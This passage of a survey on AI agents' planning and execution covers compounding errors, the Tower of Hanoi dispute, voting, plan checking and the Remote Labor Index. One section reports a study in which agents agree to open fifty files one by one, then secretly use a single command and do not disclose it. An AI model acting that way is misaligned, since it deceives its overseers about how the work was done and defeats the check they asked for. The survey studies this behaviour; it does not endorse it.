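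Bug repair offers less obvious cases. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs, where the report probably contained enough to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Each of the four models also solved some bugs without a plan that it had failed to solve with the standard one, between 4 and 16 per model after allowing for chance. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty test and then kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. But it may have memorised the fix from its training data, so these cases don't prove that skipping the test was good judgement.

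Leaving a plan is easiest to defend when the plan was only a means to a result and the agent has learned something that makes the next step unnecessary or impossible. The scoring guide in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) allows for this by judging an agent against its revised plan if it had to replan. But if the agent doesn't write the revision down, a reader of the record has to guess whether it adapted to what it learned or forgot the plan.

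Sometimes the procedure is part of what the user wants. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an auditor who asks an agent to open fifty files one at a time, without scripts or helper agents. The agent agrees, then processes all fifty with a single command. Shin measures the gap as the share of sessions in which the agent says it will comply minus the share in which it does. Six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the procedure in none of 60 sessions under the default instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then took the shortcut in all ten of its sessions.

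In the poker experiment, by contrast, actions almost always matched the stated decision. But the poker player had only one move to make, while the auditor's agent had promised fifty separate actions when a single command would produce a similar-looking answer. When Shin removed the tools that made this shortcut possible, compliance rose to about 75%, so the models could follow the procedure, at least when they couldn't take the shortcut. They also didn't ignore procedures in general, since they complied 97% of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail.

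The agent learned nothing between the promise and the command that justified the change, and it didn't tell the auditor about the change. Even if the summary of the files was correct, the auditor did not get the check that the individual readings were meant to provide.

Shin also argues that nobody can reliably detect the gap from the agent's text alone. The theorem behind this claim relies on the fact that a reader can't extract more information from a text than it contains, but this doesn't show that the text contains no information about the gap. Still, nine people who read only the agents' replies failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. A log of the commands would have shown which sessions those were. An engineer who has approved a plan needs such a log too, because the plan records only what the agent said it would do.

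## Carrying out a long plan that is already correct

An agent that sticks to its plan can also fail by getting a step wrong. To see how much such errors alone limit an agent, suppose someone supplies a correct plan and the agent only has to carry it out.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent of each other, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing $H$ steps is then $p^H$. It falls to one half when

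$$p^H = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This half-success horizon is about 69 steps for an agent with $p$ = 0.99 and about 693 steps for one with $p$ = 0.999. The second agent scores only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but its horizon is about ten times as long.

Real tasks break these assumptions. An agent may notice an error and undo it, some steps are harder than others, and accuracy may change as the work goes on. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful null model but not a confirmed law, because long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

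Differences between tasks can also make an agent's error rate seem to change during a task. Under the formula, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, as Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research group METR, reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, measured by the time a person would need. A gap larger than the formula's can arise even if the error rate is constant within each task. If an agent has 99% accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 99.9% on the other half, its average success falls to 80% at 44 steps and to 50% at 180, a factor of about four.

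Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't rule out an error rate that rises during a task, even when they seem to show it falling. Zhao then gave two open-weight reasoning models the same problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps that both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. A step's accuracy can therefore depend on the length of the whole task, which the formula doesn't allow for.

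### A running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that tests almost nothing but execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives every word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 30 and "apple" stands for 12, the correct reply is 42. The model is given both the plan, which is the series of words, and the knowledge it needs, which is the dictionary.

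The first experiment tested models of several sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, which answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, accuracy would have to be below about 95.5% per turn from the start to produce this result, but accuracy fell as the runs went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

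The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model seeing its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. With more errors in the history, their accuracy at turn 100 dropped. They call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a record full of errors with another error.

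Qwen3 models that reasoned before each turn didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. It may also be because the software removed their earlier reasoning, and they worked on each turn without referring back to past answers. The measure counts an update as correct even if it starts from a wrong total, so these models avoided adding new errors but didn't necessarily repair the old ones.

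Removing old turns from the prompt also helped a model that didn't reason. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but removing a coding agent's earlier turns could discard something important.

It isn't clear how far the good result for reasoning models extends. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), strong commercial models' accuracy on the next coding problem fell by an average of 36% when the previous five turns contained mistakes attributed to them. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

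In a second experiment, each model received many words at once and had to return only the final total. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. But a list of numbers can be added in any order, so this is a weaker test of long dependent sequences than the version with separate turns.

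### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 10 take 1,023. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to list every move without running programs. The models usually succeeded with small stacks but almost always failed once the stacks reached about eight disks.

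Shojaee and colleagues then added the algorithm to the prompt. It moves $n$ disks by moving the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the $n-1$ on top of it. The models still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers found this surprising, since following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one, and they concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps.

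The model may have gained nothing from being given the algorithm because it couldn't follow the steps, or because it already knew them and kept making mistakes in carrying them out. The algorithm is also less of a plan than Sinha and colleagues' list of words, because it is recursive and the model has to expand it into hundreds of moves while keeping track of its place. In a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, the supplied algorithm was a search that tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so the model still had to find the solution.

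Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the experiment had confused the ability to reason with the ability to type out a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution to only 12 or 13 disks, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though Lawsen ran only a small number of trials. This shows that a model can produce a correct procedure, perhaps from memory, but a computer carries it out.

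Output limits don't explain the collapse at eight disks. Lawsen accepts that it happens well before those limits are reached, and attributes it to models choosing to stop early. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the largest puzzles and pointed out that the first wrong move usually comes early. It came at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and within roughly the first 100 moves with ten, and a wrong move at that point is a different failure from leaving the list unfinished.

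Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output explanation more directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. But they hadn't given it the algorithm, so these failures could have come from planning as well as execution.

Lawsen's other objection was that some instances of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, so models lost marks for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those instances. On solvable ones, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could transport 100 pairs of people but had trouble with four or five pairs in a smaller boat. The unsolvable instances were a serious flaw in the original test, but they have little bearing on execution, because Shojaee and colleagues never supplied an algorithm for that puzzle.

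A sudden collapse also doesn't have to mean that reasoning has stopped. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. The independent-error formula fitted poorly. They got a better fit by assuming that small inaccuracies in the network accumulate over the length of the task and cause a wrong output once they pass a threshold. Under this assumption, accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then drops, much like a collapse. But this second formula failed completely in one case, so it isn't a general law either.

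Shojaee and colleagues think the models failed to produce correct lists of hundreds of moves because they couldn't follow the steps reliably, while Lawsen thinks they chose to stop early. On either view, a failed list alone is weak evidence of whether a model had a sound plan. An evaluator could test the plan by asking for the procedure separately and running it on an executor that doesn't make mistakes, as Lawsen did with the program.

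### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model carry out all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle correctly. They too supplied the strategy, but in a form that gives the next move from the current position. With an even number of disks, for example, one can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (or from the last peg back to the first) and making the only legal move of another disk. Following this rule requires knowing only where the disks are and which one moved last.

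Each call to the model contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, and a program passed both to the next call. No call included the earlier history, so the model had no record of mistakes to imitate.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning. It made roughly one error per thousand answers, which is far too many to get a million moves right in a row. To reduce errors, the system asked the model for every move several times and chose among the answers by vote.

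Suppose a single answer is right 99% of the time. If the program asks three times and takes the majority, the result is wrong only if at least two of the answers are. With independent errors, the probability of this is

$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

Making three times as many calls cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400, and raises the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error from 69 to about 2,300.

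Meyerson and colleagues used a stricter vote, which continues until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. In the worst case all the wrong answers agree with each other, and the right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution:

| Accuracy of one answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
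|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The experiment used a lead of three votes. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

All of this assumes that errors on the same step are independent, which wasn't entirely true. Some steps were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, far more often than short ones. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

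Sinha and colleagues found that voting barely helped Gemma 3 12B with the running total. One likely reason is that the votes came from the same conversation, containing the same earlier mistakes, so their errors tended to coincide. Meyerson and colleagues instead gave every call a short, clean prompt.

The reliability in this experiment is a property of the whole system. People chose the strategy and the size of the steps, and a program counted the votes and passed the position to the next step. The same system would have carried out a wrong strategy just as reliably.

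### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting lowers accuracy when a model is more often wrong than right. If each answer has a 40% chance of being correct and all the wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces have to swap places. This time the prompt contained a real strategy, and each call made one move. Models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time, and the hard moves differed between models. With voting, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved 100% of the puzzles with 14 pieces on each side, none with 15 and 96% with 16. That pattern can come from a single hard move that occurs only in some puzzles, but not from a general decline with length.

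They restored some of the context that the splitting had removed. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model wrote out the next eight moves, which could expose a mistake that wasn't visible in one move alone. The system also combined the predictions from neighbouring starting points. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 15 pieces on each side, and the older o4-mini went from solving none of the puzzles with 13 to solving 76% of them. Very small steps therefore aren't always best. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5.2, and different moves, or none, may be hard for them.

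A single model can also carry out a long procedure by itself. In Pai and Xian (2026), *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, gpt-oss-120b computed the MD5 hash of a text, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs there produced no answer, including some that the researchers had abandoned during development, so the success rate over all runs was 20%.

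Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its prompt. Runs without it usually broke down early, although the Qwen3 models had managed the running total without theirs. Pai and Xian found that putting the same text in the model's ordinary messages didn't help, so the cause may lie in the format this model was trained on. The errors were again unevenly spread. Seven of the long runs skipped the same eight of MD5's 64 rounds, and none of the successful runs did.

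Supplying a correct plan can also show where an agent's failures come from. *SciTaRC* (2026) did this with questions about tables in scientific papers. It counted a planning failure when a model failed with its own plan but succeeded with the supplied one, and an execution failure when the model failed with both. Even with a correct plan, no model answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly, and execution failures outnumbered planning failures for every model. But "execution" here covers everything the plan leaves to the model, including finding the right cells and interpreting them, so a step that looks simple in the plan can still leave the model a problem to solve.

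## The same task planned on paper and acted out step by step

Most of those experiments supplied a plan or procedure that people already knew to be correct. When a model writes its own plan, someone has to check whether it would work. If the task is specified precisely enough, a short program can check it, even if that program can't solve the task itself.

### Checking a plan line by line

Classical planning, the branch of AI that Shakey's planner STRIPS belongs to, describes a task by its possible states $S$, its actions $A$, a starting state $s_0$, a set of goal states $G$ and a function $\gamma$. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, then $\gamma(s,a)$ is the state that results from performing it. If they don't hold, $\gamma(s,a)$ is undefined and the action is *inapplicable*. To check a plan $a_1, \ldots, a_T$, the program starts from $s_0$ and computes

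$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad t = 1, \ldots, T$$

The plan is *executable* if all of these states exist. It is *valid* if, in addition, the last one is a goal state.

The usual example is Blocksworld, where a single arm rearranges blocks on a table. The arm can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table or stack it on another block. It can hold only one block at a time, and it can only take or build on a block that is *clear*, meaning nothing is on top of it.

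Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One plan is to unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A and stack A on B. It sounds sensible, but picking up B requires an empty arm, and the arm is still holding C. The checker therefore rejects the plan at its second step. One more line makes it valid:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
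|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, arm empty | Arm holds C, A and B clear on the table |
| 2 | Put C down | Arm holds C | All three blocks clear on the table, arm empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and on the table, arm empty | Arm holds B, A and C clear on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | Arm holds B, C is clear | B on C, A on the table, arm empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and on the table, arm empty | Arm holds A, B on C |
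| 6 | Stack A on B | Arm holds A, B is clear | A on B, B on C, arm empty |

No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and every move takes two actions.

A plan can also be executable without being valid. If the arm puts C down and immediately stacks A on B, all four actions are applicable, but B isn't on C. The arm would have to take A off again before it could put B on C.

The standard checker is VAL, a program that reads tasks in PDDL, a common language for describing actions and goals. It goes through the plan once and reports the first failing step and its unmet preconditions.

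### From five blocks to several hundred

Valmeekam (2022) argued in *PlanBench* that tests based on everyday tasks can't easily distinguish planning from recalling similar text. PlanBench instead used the kinds of task found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The language models of the time did poorly, often producing plans that looked plausible but failed when checked. They did even worse on an obfuscated version that replaced the meaningful names of actions and objects, a change that makes no difference to a program like STRIPS, which treats names as labels.

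PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder tasks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since added models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models received the PDDL files and two worked examples from other domains, but no tools. The classical planning programs used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. They included LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

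| | Ordinary names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The early conclusion that language models can't plan is therefore out of date. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Results varied widely between domains, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about tightening nuts with spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Of the 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners also typically needed only seconds on one processor core, whereas the language models ran on large clusters.

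Random names don't fully hide a familiar task. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, but it never identified the other four. Recognising a domain doesn't seem to have helped much, since random names lowered the total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the rest.

Changing the names in a task reduces weaker models' accuracy more. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names in Blocksworld tasks a few at a time, leaving the possible moves and the best plans unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40% when all the names for facts about the blocks had changed. The model always answered, but it wrote more malformed and inapplicable actions.

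A valid plan may still be much longer than necessary. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, used Blocksworld puzzles whose shortest solution follows from a formula. The goal is to build one tower from $m$ goal blocks, each in a different stack, and the one at the bottom of the new tower is already on the table. If $d_b$ blocks are on top of goal block $b$, the minimum number of actions is

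$$C = \sum_b 2 d_b + 2(m-1)$$

With three goal blocks under four, two and three other blocks, the shortest plan takes 18 + 4 = 22 steps. LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25 goal blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro found some optimal plans with more than 100. Gemini solved about 58% of the puzzles in this series and only 21% of them in the fewest possible steps, so the paper is too generous when it describes the model as perfectly tracking the optimal length.

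These puzzles are long, but a simple routine of uncovering each goal block and then building the tower solves them. Bohnet and colleagues made the order of clearing matter more by putting two goal blocks in every stack. Gemini still solved about as many puzzles, but its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

### Fifty tasks on paper and in a simulator

All of these tests end when the model returns its plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave models the same 50 tasks in two forms, as written problems and in a simulator where they could act. Ten tasks came from each of five domains: Blocksworld, a robot that carries balls between rooms, deliveries by truck and aeroplane, hospital beds, and the web servers described earlier. Forty of the tasks had solutions, and the shortest solution to each took between 2 and 63 actions. The models read the tasks in plain English, while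 a hidden PDDL version determined which actions were possible at each step.

In the offline tests, the model had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. The researchers compared six ways of prompting it:

- *Direct* prompting asked for the plan straight away.
- *Chain of thought* first asked the model to think step by step.
- *Plan-and-Solve* first asked for four to ten subgoals.
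- *Step-Back* first asked for the constraints that any solution must respect.
- *Self-Refine* had the model criticise and revise its own draft, looking only for errors such as unknown names or a wrong format.
- *Tree of Thoughts* built the plan in pieces of one to three actions. The model scored several continuations at each stage, and the program kept the best two.

Online, the models worked in the plain ReAct loop or in one of two extensions of it. Reflexion added short notes that the model wrote after making a malformed call. In the Critic design, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action but couldn't inspect the simulator. Each of the four models attempted every task once under each of the nine conditions, for a total of 1,800 attempts.

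The table shows the percentage of solvable tasks that each model solved. No other agent design did better than ReAct for any model.

| | Offline, direct | Offline, best strategy | Online, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |

GPT-4o with chain of thought wrote valid plans for 31 of the 40 tasks, but it solved only 16 when acting in the ReAct loop. It therefore failed in the loop on at least 15 tasks that it could plan.

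None of the gains from prompting was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With chain of thought, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed with the direct prompt, and failed one that it had solved. If the strategy made no difference, each of these ten changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time (22/1,024). But with 20 offline comparisons, some would look impressive by luck, so the correction requires a probability below 0.25% for the strongest result. To reach that, a strategy would have to solve at least ten tasks, out of 40, that the direct prompt had failed.

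Such a test could easily miss a real gain of 20 points, so the study doesn't show that chain of thought is useless. The evidence against Tree of Thoughts is stronger, since that method used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and solved fewer tasks with three of the four models.

### Why acting need not be worse

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that acting in this simulator is no harder than writing a plan. They show that for every offline planner there is an online agent that does at least as well on every task, provided the agent can make enough calls.

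The proof constructs the agent, which first makes four calls that only inspect the simulator. These return the overview, the objects, the available actions and the starting state, which are everything the offline planner reads. The agent then runs the offline planner internally, without using any calls. If the planner returns a plan, the agent performs its steps in order and declares the task finished. If the planner finds the task unsolvable, the agent reports that.

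The simulator starts in the state described to the planner, and an action always has the same effect, so every step that is applicable on paper is also applicable when the agent performs it. An invalid plan is already a failure for the offline planner, so the agent can do no worse by executing it.

The only remaining condition is the limit on calls. If $|\pi|$ is the length of the plan and $L^*$ the length of the shortest solution, the agent needs

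$$4 + |\pi| + 1 \le \max(20,\, 3L^*)$$

The longest task in the set needs at least 63 steps. An optimal plan for it takes 68 calls, and the limit is 189. All the successful offline plans fitted within their limits.

The proof depends on a predictable world with a complete description. Shakey's rooms were neither predictable nor completely described, and an agent there could do much better than any plan written in advance. The proof also establishes only that a suitable agent exists. An agent in the ReAct loop doesn't have to plan first, and the models may have been worse at solving the task when it was presented through a series of tool calls.

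Acting step by step let the agents check the current state, but they seldom did. Only 7.3% of their actions followed a new check, although the instructions advised them to look when unsure. About two thirds of the attempts at solvable tasks ended when an agent tried an action that the current state didn't allow, and checking the state would have exposed most of these errors. But infrequent checking can't explain why the agents did worse than offline planners, which can't check the state at all.

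Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. This is plausible, but the study didn't run the obvious test, which was to make an agent write out a whole plan before its first change. Inapplicable actions were about as common with the critic as without it, and its objections used so many calls that 15% of the attempts ran out of them.

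A single inapplicable action ends an agent's attempt. This rule is less unfair to the agents than it looks, because one such action also makes an offline plan invalid. But it removes a major benefit of acting, the chance to learn from an error and try something else.

The study used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models, which have no trained reasoning, because the prompting strategies date from the same period. It ran each condition once on a small set of tasks. We can't infer from the results how often current agents succeed, or whether they still do worse when acting, but the proposition would apply to any model in this simulator.

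### Tasks that have no solution

Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible. In one delivery task, the researchers had removed the only truck in the destination city. A Blocksworld task required a circular tower, with each block resting on another in the circle. The systems recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and 13 of those successes came from one task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball. They wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks.

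Finding a valid plan proves that a task is solvable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is impossible. That requires an argument that rules out every possible plan. The argument may be short, as with the missing truck, but a model that starts listing actions immediately may never search for it. In the online tests, about nine in ten of the impossible tasks that went unrecognised ended with an inapplicable action.

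Later reasoning models improved on this, though not reliably. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5 was the most robust model. Models generally handled contradictory instructions far better than missing information. A model can spot a contradiction by reading the prompt, but it can easily replace a missing fact with an assumption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when a necessary tool was missing.

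*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) studies missing tools by removing those that several different agents all relied on in successful runs. Across nine models, the rate at which agents wrongly carried on reached 73.9%. An agent might occasionally find a way round the missing tool, but when people checked the tasks, over 94% of the labels were correct. Systems with several cooperating agents carried on much less often.

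### Plans that run and still fail

A checker can catch only violations of the rules in its task description. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects to catch errors that ordinary preconditions miss. In their example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, then cuts vegetables for a salad on the same unwashed board. Every action meets its preconditions and the salad is served, but it is contaminated.

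They call this a *latent failure*, because nothing goes visibly wrong when it happens. An *immediate failure* is an inapplicable action, such as grabbing an egg while holding a bowl. Their simulator tracks contamination as it spreads from object to object, then checks at the end for unsafe food, appliances left on and similar problems. In the terms used for Blocksworld, a plan with only latent failures is executable but not valid if the goal includes a safe salad and a switched-off stove, though people rarely spell out such goals when they ask for a meal.

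Six models each wrote plans for 100 recipes. Gemini 3 Flash had the most error-free plans, with 17, followed by GPT-5.4 with 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 11. Claude had the fewest plans with latent failures (29%) and GPT-5.4 had the most (56%), but Claude had more plans with immediate failures than either GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

Lu and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 act step by step and updated it on the state after each action. Unlike in the October study, an inapplicable action didn't end the attempt.

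| GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plan, ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Acting step by step with ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Complete plan, revised after self-criticism | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Complete plan, checking each step in advance | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Acting out the task step by step removed almost all the errors that the simulator reported, but it increased the number that went unreported. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions an agent takes while recovering from an error create more opportunities for contamination. Feedback from the environment can't help an agent correct a mistake that has no visible effect until the end. Some of these mistakes can still be fixed, such as leaving a stove on, but others, such as contaminating vegetables, are irreversible.

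The most successful method had the model predict what each action would change and look for hazards before adding it to the plan. When Lu and colleagues tested each part separately, predicting the changes cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but did not reduce latent ones. Looking for hazards halved the latent failures and barely affected the rest. The model therefore had to consider what could make the result unacceptable, as well as predict how its actions would change the kitchen.

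Some of the failures may be due as much to the standard used to judge the plans as to the planning itself. One rule requires a cook to wash a dirty eggshell before cracking the egg, a step recipes seldom mention. Simply showing GPT-5.4 examples of latent failures reduced its total errors by 40%, probably in part because the examples revealed what the simulator would check.

### Work that a client would accept

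Most paid work has no formal description that a program could check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects instead. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, there are 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

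The best agent achieved 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the July agents also had a stronger setup than the first ones, with up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs.

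Like other success rates, the automation rate doesn't separate bad plans from bad execution, and nobody scores the plan. A model could write an excellent plan for an animated advertisement and score nothing because it couldn't operate the animation software. PlanBench is almost the reverse, since it scores only the plan.

Judging the finished work is difficult. One client wanted a redesigned bathroom as a 3D model with realistic images. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image from an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was meant to do so, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

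The Center for AI Safety found that a critic still improved results when used during the work. In the July setup, a second agent opened the files, took screenshots and compared the result with the brief, and the first agent then revised its work. The critic in the October study had not improved the success rate, but it could only reread the history, not inspect the product.

A model can do good enough work on two projects in five and still fall short of a good employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

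The models' success rates in the July results also didn't fall as projects took professionals longer, which doesn't fit the idea that long tasks fail mainly because small errors add up. Agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. On work this varied, the skills a project needs seem to matter more than its length.

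## How much to deliberate before acting

More deliberation doesn't always help, as the poor results of Tree of Thoughts showed. Even useful deliberation takes time and money, and the world may change while the agent is thinking. An agent therefore needs a way to decide when to stop deliberating.

### What another round of thought is worth

The classical theory treats a computation as a choice with a benefit and a cost. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, valued a computation by the expected improvement in the agent's action, minus the cost of the time it takes. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action under Scarce Resources*, had already defined a similar quantity from the beliefs an agent might hold after computing. Let $Q(a)$ be the agent's current estimate of the value of action $a$, and $Q_c(a)$ its estimate after computation $c$. The value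 of the computation is then

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q_c(a)\Big] - \max_a Q(a) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The agent doesn't know in advance what it will conclude, so the first term is an average over the possible conclusions. Without the cost, the expression has the same form as the value of perfect information in the key-and-door experiment, but thinking may still leave the agent unsure which action is best.

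On this account, a computation is worth the time it takes only if it changes what the agent does. In *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, Liu (1999) writes that computation isn't worth doing when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when it can't make a difference.

Both cases can come up in one decision. Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts has to choose between two edits, exactly one of which will work. It gives edit A a 60% chance of working and edit B a 40% chance. A working edit is worth 100 and a broken one is worth 0. The agent can trace through the code once more before choosing. This identifies the right edit 80% of the time, but the tokens and delay reduce the value of the result by 8.

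If the agent acts now, it picks A and expects 60. If it traces the code first, it will do best to follow the result either way, and it will be right 80% of the time. The gain is 20 and the cost is 8, so the first round is worth 12. A second round of the same kind is not worth having on its own:

| First round points to | Chance that this edit is right | Chance of being right after a second round | Gain | Gain minus cost |
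|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 86% | 0 | −8 |
| B | 73% | 80% | 7.3 | −0.7 |

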